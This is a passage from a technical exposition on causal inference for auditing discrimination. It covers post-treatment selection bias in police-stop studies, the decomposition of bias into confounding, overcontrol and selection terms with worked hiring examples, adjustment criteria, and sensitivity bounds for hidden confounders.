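- Force is at least as likely in stops that would happen whatever the person's race as in stops that would not.
- Given the recorded circumstances, officers meet minority and White civilians in comparable situations.

Knox and colleagues applied the correction to about five million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, reanalysing a study by the economist Roland Fryer. They calculated a ρ of 0.32 for Black civilians from earlier research that compared stops with past arrest rates. Another study found evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8% of stops of White people and 2.5% of stops of Black people, which implies that ρ is at least 0.34.

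| New York, 2003–13 | Usual method | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of force against Black and Hispanic civilians due to race | 10% | 39% |
| Black and Hispanic civilians whom officers laid hands on because of race | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Black and Hispanic civilians whom officers handcuffed because of race | 10,000 | 56,000 |

(Two corrections followed. The *Erratum* (2020) changed one comparison in the text: officers pushed at least 22 more Hispanic civilians per 1,000 encounters against a wall because of their ethnicity, not 26, while the usual method gave 2.4. The *Corrigendum* (2026) disclosed that a table of estimates for Black civilians had used ρ = 0.35 instead of 0.32, which changed the numbers slightly but not the conclusions.)

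The corrected figures are only as reliable as the estimate of ρ. If ρ were zero, meaning that no stops were racially motivated, the 39% would fall to 10%. Knox and colleagues consider their estimate of ρ conservative because past arrests probably reflect discrimination too, but the records are compatible with almost any value of ρ.

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, accept the criticism of the usual method but warn against averaging effects over stopped people. Such an average can be negative even when officers discriminate against minorities both in stops and in the use of force. Suppose 100 of 1,000 encounters involve minority civilians. Officers would stop anyone in 10% of situations, only a minority civilian in 20%, and only a White civilian in 10%. They use force in 22% of minority stops and 20% of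 White stops. Across all encounters, being from a minority raises the risk of force from 4% to 6.6%. Among the 210 people stopped, it lowers the average risk by about 5.5 percentage points, because 90 of them are White people whom officers would not have stopped had they belonged to a minority. Knox and colleagues assume that such stops do not happen.

Zhao and colleagues prefer the ratio of the two risks across all encounters. They show that it equals the ratio in the records times a bias factor, the odds that a stop involves a minority civilian divided by the odds that an encounter does. In the example with serious and minor stops, if officers meet equal numbers of minority and White civilians in the same mix of situations, they make 100 minority stops for every 70 White ones. The recorded ratio is 24/30 = 0.8 and the bias factor is 100/70, so the true ratio is about 1.14, or 24 uses of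 force against minority civilians for every 21 against White civilians.

This method does not require ρ, or the assumption that officers never stop people only for being White. In the New York data, it suggests the usual method may understate the effect of race by a factor of ten or more. But it requires data on the racial mix of encounters, which nobody recorded. Zhao and colleagues use population and police-contact surveys as substitutes, but Knox and colleagues are sceptical of population figures because police often stop people who live elsewhere.

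*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) defends the usual method for a narrower question. Its main example is a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people whom the police have arrested. Race can influence the arrest through the officer's perception and the charge through the prosecutor's perception. When the question is how the prosecutor treats arrested people, the cause under study is the prosecutor's perception of race. The arrest comes before that perception, so it is not a consequence of it.

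They estimate how much charging would differ on average if the prosecutor perceived the same arrested people as Black instead of White. This estimate requires what they call subset ignorability, which means that among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, the race the prosecutor perceives is independent of the decisions the prosecutor would make under either perception. It also requires overlap, which means both races occur at every combination of those characteristics. Neither condition requires the arrests to be fair or the researcher to know everything that led to them.

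They tested this in a simulation where being Black raised the chance of arrest by 20 to 40 percentage points. Prosecutors saw only race, criminal history and the officer's report. An analyst who had all three accurately estimated the discrimination in charging, however discriminatory the arrests were, and about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Without the officer's report, the analyst underestimated the discrimination, and at most 30% of the intervals contained the true value. Black people in the simulation were less often involved in a drug deal, so the reports on them gave prosecutors less reason to charge, which an analyst without the reports could not see.

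Gaebler and colleagues studied felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black and 50% of White people arrested. After controlling for criminal history, alleged offence and other case details, the estimated effect of being Black on the charging rate was −0.8 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to +0.2). The raw gap between men and women was 6 points, and the estimated effect of being male was +2.5 points. These results would be wrong if prosecutors relied on something missing from the data. For example, if police arrested Black people on weaker evidence and the data did not record the strength of the evidence, a real penalty against Black people in charging could look like equal treatment.

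The two sides disagree partly because they ask different questions. In the example with serious and minor stops, officers use force at the same rate against everyone they stop in a given situation, so the effect of race after the stop is zero. The effect that includes the stop is +3 points, and the raw comparison gives −6 points. Even the zero would be hard to establish from the records, because the minor stops include no White civilians to compare with.

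Gaebler and colleagues add that every study population is already selected. Knox and colleagues start from the people an officer sees, which still leaves out the decision about which neighbourhoods to patrol. But Gaebler and colleagues concede that discrimination in the use of force is hard to measure when the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force. The suspicion that leads to the stop may also lead to force, and the records do not capture it. A prosecutor's information, by contrast, is mostly in a file that a researcher can read.

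## Separating the parts when several act at once

A police stop is both a mediator between race and force and a collider between race and the officer's suspicion. Comparing only stopped people therefore removes part of the effect of race and opens a non-causal path. If race and force also share an unrecorded common cause, the comparison has overcontrol, selection and confounding bias.

Each formula so far assumes that only one kind of bias is present. For mixtures, Detommaso and colleagues write the bias as a sum in Theorem 2.10 of their paper. The sum has one term for the attribute, which can contain confounding bias, and one term for each variable the auditor controls for, which can contain overcontrol or selection bias.

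### An example with all three kinds of bias

Suppose the auditor of the hiring system has no data on socio-economic status and controls for the previous employer. Suppose also that a hidden variable W, commercial skill, raises people's scores and leads them to the employers where conservatives more often work. W has variance 1 and is independent of status and belief.

| Variable | Equation | In the analysis |
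|---|---|---|
| Z, socio-economic status | Z = U_Z | hidden |
| W, commercial skill | W = U_W | hidden |
| A, political belief | A = Z + U_A | attribute |
| M, previous employer | M = 0.5A + W + U_M | controlled for |
| Y, score | Y = −0.5A + 0.6Z − 0.4M + 0.4W + U_Y | output |

The total effect of belief is still −0.7, since belief does not influence skill. To find the measured slope, compare two candidates with the same type of employer who are one unit of conservatism apart. The more conservative one differs in three ways:

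- The system takes off 0.5 points for the belief itself.
- This candidate has half a unit more status on average, which adds 0.3 points.
- This candidate has a quarter of a unit less commercial skill on average, which takes off 0.1 points.

The difference in skill comes from holding the employer fixed. One more unit of conservatism would normally raise M by 0.5. If M stays the same, W and U_M must together be 0.5 lower. They have equal variances, so each accounts for half of the drop.

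The measured slope is therefore −0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.3, and the bias is +0.4. An auditor who read this slope as the total effect would miss more than half of the penalty for conservatism.

### Where the terms come from

Bias arises because the mix of backgrounds shifts with the attribute. Let u stand for the background factors other than those of the attribute and the controlled variables. In the example, these are U_Z, U_W and U_Y. With one controlled variable C, the density of u among people with A = a and C = c is

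p(u | a, c) = p(u) × p(a | causes of A) × p(c | causes of C) / p(a, c).

Each further control would add a factor like the one for C. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the bias has a separate term for each variable. The other two densities do not contribute to the bias, because p(u) does not depend on a, and p(a, c) is the same for everyone in the comparison and so cannot vary with their outputs.

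In the notation used here, the attribute's term amounts to

T_A = Cov(Y, ∂ log p(a | causes of A)/∂a | A=a, C=c).

Belief has mean Z and variance 1 among candidates with status Z, so the derivative of the log density is Z − a. It is larger for richer candidates, whose status makes strongly conservative beliefs more likely. Each unit of status adds 0.6 points to the score, and status has variance 0.5 among candidates with the same belief and employer, so the covariance is 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.3. If the auditor controlled for status, Z would be the same for everyone in the comparison, so the term would be zero.

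The term for a controlled variable has two parts:

T_C = −E[(∂Y/∂C) × (dC/da) | A=a, C=c] + Cov(Y, ∂ log p(c | causes of C)/∂a | A=a, C=c).

The part with the expectation is the overcontrol bias. dC/da is how much C changes per unit change in the attribute when everyone's background factors stay the same. For the employer, this part is −(−0.4 × 0.5) = +0.2, as before.

The covariance measures how holding C fixed changes the mix of backgrounds. For the employer, the derivative of the log density is 0.5 × (m − 0.5a − W), or 0.5U_M. Among candidates with the same belief and employer, each extra unit of commercial skill comes with a U_M one unit lower and a score 0.4 points higher. The variance of skill among these candidates is 1/2, so the covariance is 0.5 × (−0.4 × 0.5) = −0.1, which is the selection bias.

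The employer's term is the sum of the two parts, +0.1. Adding the attribute's +0.3 gives the bias of +0.4 found by direct comparison.

The single-mechanism results follow as special cases. For example, the recruiter's priority rating does not influence the score, so the expectation in its term is zero, and the covariance gives −φ(θ + φτ)/(1 + φ²), the selection bias derived earlier.

(Anyone implementing the theorem should check the sign. The proof in the paper's appendix has a minus sign that equation 8 in the main text lacks. The hiring example shows why it is needed: as belief rises, a candidate's U_M has to fall for the employer to stay the same. With the sign reversed, controlling for the employer would appear to overstate the penalty for conservatism, when it actually understates it.)

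### What the formula requires

The theorem requires the structural equations, including those for hidden variables. In the example, the −0.1 depends on how strongly commercial skill affects both the employer and the score, but nobody has measured commercial skill. An auditor who does not know these coefficients has to assume them, and the accuracy of the resulting term depends on the assumed values.

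The variables must also be continuous and the equations differentiable, since every term contains a derivative. Finally, each equation must be invertible in the variable's own background factor. Once we know a candidate's belief, skill and employer, the equation for M leaves only one possible value of U_M. If the equation contained the square of U_M instead, values of 1 and −1 would produce the same employer, and we could not tell them apart from the data.

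A yes-or-no variable such as being shortlisted fails these conditions, because many backgrounds lead to the same decision. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) derives separate formulas for such cases. It distinguishes between looking only at people with one value of the collider and adjusting for the collider in a linear regression, which can produce different biases, as the earlier shortlist examples showed.

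### Estimating the terms

In linear models with normal variables, we can calculate the terms by hand. For other models, Detommaso and colleagues estimate them numerically:

1. Infer the background factors from the data. Each person's attribute and controlled variables make some background profiles more probable than others. A Laplace approximation finds the most probable profile and fits a normal distribution around it. Importance sampling draws profiles from a convenient distribution and gives more weight to those that fit the person better.
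2. Compute the derivatives in the formula by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to the program that encodes the equations.
3. Average the results over the inferred profiles to obtain the expectations and covariances.
4. Read off the term for the attribute and the term for each controlled variable.

For a candidate in the combined example with belief 1 and employer type 1, status has mean 0.5 and commercial skill has mean 0.25, both with variance 1/2. These distributions are normal, so the Laplace approximation is exact. In other cases, it can mislead when two very different backgrounds are about equally probable, because it describes only one of them. Importance sampling can represent both, but it may need many draws if few of them fit the data.

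The terms generally vary from person to person, so an auditor who wants one figure for the whole system has to average them over the people in the data. In linear models with normal variables, like this one, the terms are the same for everyone.

Detommaso and colleagues also propose using the estimates to train predictive models with causal regularisation, which discourages a model from relying on non-causal associations.

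### One variable can combine several mechanisms

The employer's term is only +0.1 because a selection bias of −0.1 partly offsets an overcontrol bias of +0.2. The formula attributes bias to variables, and one variable can bias the comparison in more than one way. The balance between the two biases in this example depends on how strongly commercial skill raises the score.

| Points per unit of skill | Attribute's term | Overcontrol in M's term | Selection in M's term | Measured slope |
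|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

When skill is worth 0.8 points, the employer's term is zero, so the slope is −0.4 whether or not the auditor controls for the employer. An auditor who added the employer to the regression and saw no change might conclude that the employer plays no part in the disparity, even though belief lowers scores through the employer by 0.2 points per unit.

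When skill is worth 2 points, the slope equals the total effect of −0.7 because the three biases happen to cancel. A small change in any coefficient would make the two differ, so we can't tell from the correct estimate here whether the controls were well chosen.

An auditor who needs to separate the mechanisms can report each part of the employer's term on its own, since the formula computes both. The attribute's term still combines all the confounders. Partial abduction, described earlier, divides confounding bias among the factors that produce it.

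### Collider bias in the attribute's term

The attribute's term does not always measure confounding. Suppose a candidate's parents' politics, P, shape the candidate's belief, and aptitude, Q, raises the score. Both also affect the type of school, C. In this separate example, all background factors again have variance 1:

- A = P + U_A
- C = P + Q + U_C
- Y = −0.7A + 0.6Q + U_Y

There is no confounding here, and the slope without controls is the correct −0.7. Controlling for school (C) opens the path A ← P → C ← Q → Y, because school is a collider on it. An auditor might think school is safe to control for because it comes before the candidate's adult beliefs.

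Of two candidates from the same type of school, the more conservative one probably has more conservative parents. The parents' politics help explain the choice of school, so high aptitude is less likely to be the reason for it. Each additional unit of conservatism therefore goes with 0.2 units less aptitude, which lowers the score by 0.12 points, and the slope becomes −0.82.

All of this bias appears in the attribute's term, and the term for school is zero because belief does not affect school. An auditor who labelled the attribute's term "confounding" would look for a missing confounder to add, but the remedy is to drop a control.

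The choice is harder if the school itself helps candidates, with each unit of C adding κ points to the score. Leaving school out now creates a confounding bias of κ/2, because parents' politics influence both belief and school. Controlling for school removes this bias but leaves the collider bias of −0.12. For positive κ, controlling gives the smaller bias when κ is above 0.24. At κ = 0.4, the bias is +0.20 without the control and −0.12 with it.

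Researchers disagree about whether to control for a variable that may be both a confounder and a collider. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* aims to inform this decision when the variables are binary. Its formulas let researchers compare the size of the confounding bias that remains if they don't control for the variable with the size of the collider bias they introduce if they do.

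### The confounding share depends on the other controls

Controls can also change the amount of confounding. If we remove commercial skill from the hiring example and let status influence the employer directly, then M = 0.5A + Z + U_M. Each unit of status now raises the score by 0.6 points directly and lowers it by 0.4 through the employer, for a net gain of 0.2.

Without controls, the confounding bias is 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.1 and the slope is −0.6. Controlling for the employer has two consequences for the attribute's term:

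- It blocks the influence of status through the employer, so each unit of status now makes a difference of 0.6 points instead of 0.2.
- It reveals something about status. Belief and employer together predict status better than belief alone, so the variance of status among comparable candidates falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

The attribute's term is now 0.6 × 1/3 = +0.2, twice as large as without the control. In the original example, where status does not directly affect the employer, the term stays at +0.3 when the auditor controls for the employer.

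Status also enters the employer's term. The employer is a collider between belief and status, so holding it fixed creates a selection bias of −0.1, in addition to the overcontrol bias of +0.2. The total bias is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.3, and the slope is −0.4.

An auditor who asks how much bias comes from unrecorded status could therefore get several answers. Without controls, the bias is +0.1. With the employer held fixed, the attribute's term is +0.2, but status also contributes the −0.1 in the employer's term, for a net +0.1. Because confounding bias depends on the controls, a report that gives a figure for it should list them.

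### Mediators that are also colliders

The employer's double role causes problems even for an auditor who has recorded every confounder of belief and score. The following table again uses the version in which commercial skill is worth 0.4 points.

| Controls | Attribute's term | Employer's term | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3 | none | −0.4 |
| Employer | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Employer and skill | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
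| Status | 0 | none | −0.7 |
| Status and employer | 0 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Status, employer and skill | 0 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

Controlling for status alone gives the total effect of −0.7. Adding the employer gives −0.6, which is neither the total effect nor the direct effect of −0.5. Getting the direct effect also requires controlling for commercial skill, which closes the path through the collider.

However, adding skill makes the estimate worse for an auditor who wants the total effect and has already controlled for the employer. It removes the selection bias, which was offsetting half of the overcontrol bias. Removing the employer from the regression removes both biases.

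*Regression and Causality* (2020) describes a similar path in a hypothetical medical study. Inclusion in the study, C, depends on the treatment, A, and on L, a consequence of unmeasured heart disease, U. Heart disease also affects the risk of death, Y, so restricting the analysis to included people opens the path A → C ← L ← U → Y. The people in the study have lower stress levels and may therefore be less likely to die in the following year. If the researchers had measured heart disease, they could block the path by controlling for it.

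Graduate admissions at Berkeley may have involved the same problem, because an applicant's academic preparation could affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. The 20-point gap in favour of women in department A could have arisen because the department favoured them, or because the women who applied to a department where men would greatly outnumber them were mostly well prepared.

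The second explanation could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a department admits 80% of well-prepared applicants and 40% of others, regardless of sex. If all the women who apply are well prepared but only half of the men are, the department admits 80% of the women and 60% of the men. The direct effect of sex is zero, and the 20-point gap is selection bias. We can't distinguish this from favouritism using only admission rates by sex and department, but we could with data on the applicants' preparation.

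Differences in preparation could also hide discrimination. If the same department lowered every woman's chance of admission by 20 percentage points, it would admit 60% of both women and men. Bickel and colleagues' conclusion that the committees seemed fair therefore depends on whether the men and women who applied to each department were about equally qualified.

### Choosing between two biased estimates

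Sometimes no available set of controls gives the right answer. One experiment by Detommaso and colleagues concerns the choice between overcontrol and confounding when a confounder is missing from the data. A small change to the hiring example shows what is at stake. Suppose status affects the score only through the employer:

- M = 0.5A + ζZ + U_M
- Y = −0.5A − 0.4M + U_Y

Here ζ is how strongly status influences the employer. The total effect of belief is again −0.7, and status is hidden. If the auditor leaves the employer out, status confounds the comparison. Controlling for the employer closes the path through status but also removes the indirect effect of belief from the estimate.

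| ζ | Bias without the control | Bias with the control | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 | leave the employer out |
| 1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | equally large errors |
| 2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | control for the employer |

Never controlling for consequences of the attribute would give the larger error when ζ = 2. But to choose the option with the smaller bias, an auditor has to know ζ, and the data do not include status. The auditor can instead calculate both biases for a range of plausible values of ζ. If one choice is better across the whole range, the decision does not depend on the exact value. Otherwise, the auditor can report both slopes. When ζ is positive, the two biases have opposite signs, so the total effect lies between the slopes, which are −1.1 and −0.5 at ζ = 2.

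The statin simulation compares more sets of controls. The reference value for the effect of the dose on heart disease was −0.1082, so a bias of +0.11 would make the drug look useless. Controlling for the four confounders alone gave the least bias, and using no controls gave the most. The sets that added later cholesterol or headache fell in between.

This ranking depends on the simulation's coefficients, which made the confounders strong and the path through later cholesterol relatively weak. None of the paper's experiments uses fairness data. The ranking is different in the combined hiring example. When status is hidden, the bias is +0.3 with no controls and +0.4 after controlling for the employer, so an auditor who concluded from the simulation that any control is better than none would make the estimate worse.

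## When the parts can be computed from data

The calculations so far have used the equations of the hiring system, but an auditor usually has only records and a causal graph. A quantity is identified from the data if every model that fits both the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables gives it the same value. If two such models give different values, collecting more data on the same variables will not show which is correct.

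### The adjustment criterion

The usual way to compute a total effect is covariate adjustment. The auditor finds the average output among people who share the same attribute and the same controls, then averages over the controls as they occur in the whole population. With a single control Z,

E[Y | do(A=a)] = Σ E[Y | A=a, Z=z] P(z),

where the sum runs over all values z.

The equation is valid only for some controls. In 2010, Ilya Shpitser, Tyler VanderWeele and James Robins published a complete criterion for choosing them, which Detommaso and colleagues restate. A set of controls satisfies it if:

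- no control lies on a causal path from the attribute to the output or is a consequence of a variable on such a path (the output counts as being on the path, but the attribute does not)
- the controls close every non-causal path between the attribute and the output.

In the running example, the auditor should control for socio-economic status (Z) and leave out the previous employer (M), which is on a causal path. The auditor must also leave out a recruiter's priority rating (S), because the output score affects it.

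In the coin example, the auditor needs only the table of selection rates. Half of all candidates are rich, so the system would select 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% if everyone were conservative and 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% if everyone were liberal. The total effect is −10 percentage points, and subtracting it from the disparity of +14 points gives the bias of +24 points. The calculation requires both conservatives and liberals at each level of wealth.

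The criterion also resolves the earlier dilemma about schools. Parents' politics and a candidate's aptitude both influenced the type of school, and the school raised scores, so the estimate was biased with or without a control for school. An auditor who has a record of the parents' politics can control for that alone, which closes both non-causal paths and gives the correct estimate of −0.7.

### The same criterion in terms of background factors

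Theorem 2.4 in Detommaso et al. gives an equivalent condition. Adjustment works if and only if, given the controls, the attribute is independent of every exogenous factor that matters for the output. A factor matters if it still helps determine the output once we know the attribute and any controls that are not consequences of the attribute.

When the auditor controls for status, the relevant factors are U_M and U_Y, which are both independent of belief. Each type of bias violates the condition differently. The last row uses a rating equal to the score plus noise of variance 1.

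| Bias | Controls | Factor that violates the condition | How it varies with belief a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | none | U_Z | its mean is a/2 |
| Overcontrol | status, employer | U_M | it equals m − 0.5a |
| Selection | status, recruiter's rating | U_Y | its mean rises by about 0.32 per unit of a |

In the overcontrol row, U_M counts as a relevant factor even though it has no further influence on the score once the employer is fixed. Under the theorem, relevance is judged before the auditor controls for any consequence of the attribute. If it were judged afterward, a control that removes part of the total effect would satisfy the condition.

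(The equivalence also needs an assumption called faithfulness, which says that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. In the earlier case where a recruiter's preference for conservatives exactly offsets their lower scores, belief is independent of U_Y given the rating, although the graphical criterion forbids controlling for the rating. The theorem doesn't list this assumption, but its proof relies on it.)

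### Zero bias without identification

The bias is zero when covariate adjustment can identify the effect. Proposition 2.7 and the paper's conclusion claim only this, but the abstract says "if, and only if", which is wrong because the bias can also be zero when adjustment cannot identify the effect.

To see why, change one number in the running example so that the system rewards employers typical of conservatives:

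- M = 0.5A + U_M
- Y = −0.5A + 0.6Z + 0.6M + U_Y

The total effect of belief is −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.2. Suppose status is hidden and the auditor controls for the employer. The hidden status adds a confounding bias of +0.3, and controlling for the employer adds an overcontrol bias of −0.3. The measured slope is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, which equals the total effect.

The bias is zero even though the analysis violates both parts of the adjustment criterion. The faithfulness assumption does not rule out this example, because no two variables in it are independent unless the graph implies that they are. The bias depends on an average over all the background factors, which can be zero even when the factors vary with the attribute.

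An auditor who learned that the slope was correct might trust the method and use it again. If the company then reduces the reward for the employer from 0.6 to 0.4, the total effect changes from −0.2 to −0.3, which means the system penalises conservatism 50% more. The auditor would see no change, because the slope with the employer held fixed stays at −0.2.

### What remains computable when a confounder is hidden

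Parts of the disparity can sometimes be computed even when the adjustment criterion fails. In the original running example with status hidden, the auditor can still compute the indirect effect. The slope of the employer variable on belief is 0.5, and status does not distort it because status influences the employer only through belief. The slope of the score on the employer, with belief held fixed, is −0.4. Multiplying the two slopes gives the correct indirect effect of −0.2.

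The rest of the raw slope is also −0.2, and it combines a direct effect of −0.5 with a confounding bias of +0.3. The auditor cannot separate these two using the records. If belief had no direct effect, the indirect effect would be the total effect, and the auditor could compute it without recording status. Pearl called this the front-door criterion.

It fails if the employer and the score share an unrecorded cause, such as commercial skill in the previous section, because the second slope would then be wrong.

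Some researchers study how an intermediate variable contributes to a disparity, without estimating the effect of the attribute itself. In *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, Yu and Elwert (2024) split a difference between two groups using a yes-or-no treatment, such as graduating from college. The disparity can arise because one group gets the treatment more often, because the treatment helps one group more on average, or because the people who would benefit most are more likely to get it in one group than in the other. A fourth component is the disparity that would remain if nobody got the treatment. They call the third mechanism "selection", but it refers to who gets the treatment, whereas selection bias comes from who is included in the data.

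For example, if a training course raises everyone's chance of being hired by 20 percentage points, and 50% of liberals but only 20% of conservatives take it, the difference in attendance adds 6 points to the disparity. To compute this, the auditor must have data on the common causes of taking the course and being hired, but doesn't have to assume anything about the causes of political belief.

### Dividing the confounding bias

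Covariate adjustment gives the total spurious effect, but dividing it among the confounders is harder. As explained earlier, the data determine every share if each recorded confounder has its own independent background factor and the analyst freezes the factors in causal order. Plecko and Bareinboim give the formula in their Theorem 2. With the first i factors frozen, the average output is

Σ E[Y | A=a, z] P(later confounders | first i confounders, A=a) P(first i confounders),

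where the sum runs over all values z of the confounders. The formula contains only recorded variables. It works because the first i factors fully determine the first i confounders, so freezing the recorded variables has the same result as freezing the hidden factors.

Attributes fixed at birth rarely fit this description, because their links to confounders usually come from hidden shared causes. Suppose a hidden factor F₁ in a family's history influences ethnicity and birthplace, and another, F₂, influences ethnicity and the parents' wealth. Suppose also that birthplace affects the parents' wealth, and that birthplace and wealth both affect the score.

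For such graphs, Plecko and Bareinboim define the anchor set of a group of hidden factors as the recorded variables, other than the attribute, that these factors directly influence. Theorem 4 states that the data identify the average output with those factors frozen if two conditions hold:

- the output is not in the anchor set
- the group includes every hidden factor that contributes to the spurious effect and influences a variable in the anchor set, directly or indirectly.

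F₁ alone meets both conditions, and so do F₁ and F₂ together. F₂ alone fails the second because its anchor set is wealth, which F₁ also influences through birthplace. If wealth were not recorded, F₂ would directly influence the score in the graph of recorded variables, and any group containing F₂ would fail the first condition.

However, these conditions are not sufficient. One of the paper's own examples, which has no arrow between the two confounders, meets them but has no unique answer. In that example, F₁, F₂ and three other factors are fair coins:

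- Z₁ = 1 if F₁ and a second coin are both 1
- Z₂ = 1 if F₂ or a third coin is 1
- A = 1 if a fourth coin is 1 and at least one of F₁ and F₂ is 1
- Y = A + Z₁ + Z₂

In a rival model, F₁ equals 1 with probability 1/4, and Z₁ equals F₁. A equals 1 with probability 1/2 if F₁ or F₂ is 1, and with probability 1/6 otherwise. Everything else stays the same. The two models have the same graph and produce identical data on A, Z₁, Z₂ and Y, but they divide the spurious effect at A = 1 differently when F₁ is frozen first.

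| Model | Share of F₁ | Share of F₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plecko and Bareinboim's | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Rival | 0.073 | 0.094 | 0.167 |

The proof does not account for the attribute being a collider between the two hidden factors. F₁ therefore carries information about F₂ among people with A = 1, and recording Z₁ does not fully reveal F₁. The total is the same in both models because freezing every factor removes the problem.

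The COMPAS result reported earlier attributed most of the spurious effect to age and the rest to sex. If hidden shared causes link race to both age and sex, the data and the graph determine the total spurious effect but not how much of it belongs to each. The automated reporting tool from 2026 also divides the spurious effect in causal order, so it would have the same limit.

### Recovering from a selected sample

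Elias Bareinboim, Jin Tian and Pearl have studied when a quantity in the full population can be computed from a selected sample. The simplest case where it can be is when selection depends only on the attribute. If union records contain most liberals and few conservatives but are otherwise a random sample of each group, the selection doesn't affect the average score in each group.

An auditor can also correct for selection on a recorded confounder if they know how common each of its values is in the population. In the modified coin example, being conservative lowers the chance of selection by 20 points among the rich and has no effect among the poor. Suppose the data include every rich candidate but only a fifth of the poor ones. Averaging over the sample gives an effect of about −17 points, because five-sixths of these candidates are rich. If a census shows that only half of all candidates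 are rich, reweighting gives the correct effect of −10 points. Juan Correa, Tian and Bareinboim later extended the adjustment criterion to cases like this, which combine selected and external data.

Under the graph A → S ← Y, the parts can't be computed from the data, because the output affects who enters the data. The earlier shortlist had 90 conservatives with high scores and 50 with low scores, and 50 liberals with high scores and 10 with low scores. It came from a population in which belief had no effect. But a recruiter who picked half of all candidates at random could produce the same shortlist from a population of 180 conservatives with high scores and 100 with low scores, and 100 liberals with high scores and 20 with low scores. In that population, the disparity of −19 points would be real.

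The auditor could tell the two apart by learning the recruiter's selection probabilities. Dividing each shortlist count by its probability (90/0.9, 50/0.5, 50/0.5 and 10/0.1) gives 100 people in every category, so the disparity disappears.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews et al., 2024) points out that membership in a dataset is almost always a consequence of the protected attribute, so causal graphs drawn only for the people in the data can be wrong. An auditor using these recovery methods has to add the selection process to the graph.

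### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

If a confounder is missing from the records, the auditor can run a sensitivity analysis, which means assuming a strength for the confounder, computing the effect, and repeating this for a range of strengths. The auditor then reports how strong the confounding must be to explain away the result, and experts judge whether that strength is plausible. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

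Suppose the auditor in the running example knows how status affects belief but not how it affects scores. The raw slope is −0.4, and the bias increases by 0.5 for each point that a unit of status adds to the score.

| Assumed points per unit of status | Bias | Implied total effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.9 |

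All five rows fit the data equally well, but the penalty disappears only if each additional unit of status lowers scores by 0.8 points. An auditor who is confident that status does not lower scores can conclude that the penalty is at least 0.4, even without knowing exactly how much status affects scores.

Kilbertus and colleagues applied this idea to counterfactual fairness, which requires a model to make the same prediction for a person as it would if that person belonged to another group. They first built a predictor that is fair under a guessed graph with no hidden confounding. They then let the background factors of the features be correlated, up to a chosen limit, and searched for the correlations that made the predictor most unfair. They measured unfairness as the average squared difference between the predictions for actual people and for their counterfactual versions.

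They tested the method on US law students' grades and on a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, with race as the protected attribute. In both datasets, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, then levelled off. It stayed below the figures for two ordinary predictors, one with access to race and one without. The figures are not fully comparable, though, because those for the ordinary predictors measure how far their predictions are from the supposedly fair predictor's.

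### Bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious parts

The method of Kilbertus and colleagues allows hidden confounding only between features. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, also allow hidden causes that link the attribute to the output, the mediators or the recorded confounders. They compute upper and lower bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects.

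The assumed strength of the hidden confounding is a number Γ, which is at least 1. Let p be the share of people with A = a among those with the same recorded confounders. For every value u of the hidden confounder,

1/[(1 − Γ)p + Γ] ≤ P(u | A=a) / P(u | do(A=a)) ≤ 1/[(1 − 1/Γ)p + 1/Γ].

With two groups, this means the hidden confounder can multiply or divide a person's odds of having the attribute by at most Γ. If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the coin example, the odds of being conservative are 1 overall, 4 for rich candidates and 1/4 for poor ones, so hidden wealth corresponds to Γ = 4.

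Suppose an auditor sees only the selection rates, 52% for conservatives and 38% for liberals. With Γ = 4, any type of candidate must be at least 0.625 times as common in the whole population as in either political group. If everyone were conservative, the system would therefore select at least 0.52 × 0.625 = 32.5%. If everyone were liberal, it would reject at least 0.62 × 0.625 = 38.75%, and so select at most 61.25%. The lowest possible total effect is therefore 32.5% − 61.25%, or about −29 points. The other bounds follow in the same way.

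| Γ | Lowest total effect | Highest total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +14 points | +14 points |
| 1.37 | 0 | +26 |
| 2 | −14.5 | +35.5 |
| 4 | −29 | +46 |

The true effect is −10 points, which lies within the bounds for Γ = 4 but not those for Γ = 1.37. An auditor who thinks an unrecorded factor could plausibly change the odds of being conservative by more than 37% can't be sure of even the sign of the effect.

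Path-specific effects take an extra step, because each involves a combination of situations that can never occur together for one person. Schröder and colleagues rewrite each effect as a sum of terms with a single intervention, bound each term, and add up the bounds. They show that the resulting bounds are as narrow as the assumptions allow.

They also trained a neural network to keep these worst-case effects close to zero. In one simulation with hidden confounding of the direct effect, the estimated bounds were as follows.

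| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Trained on the bounds | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

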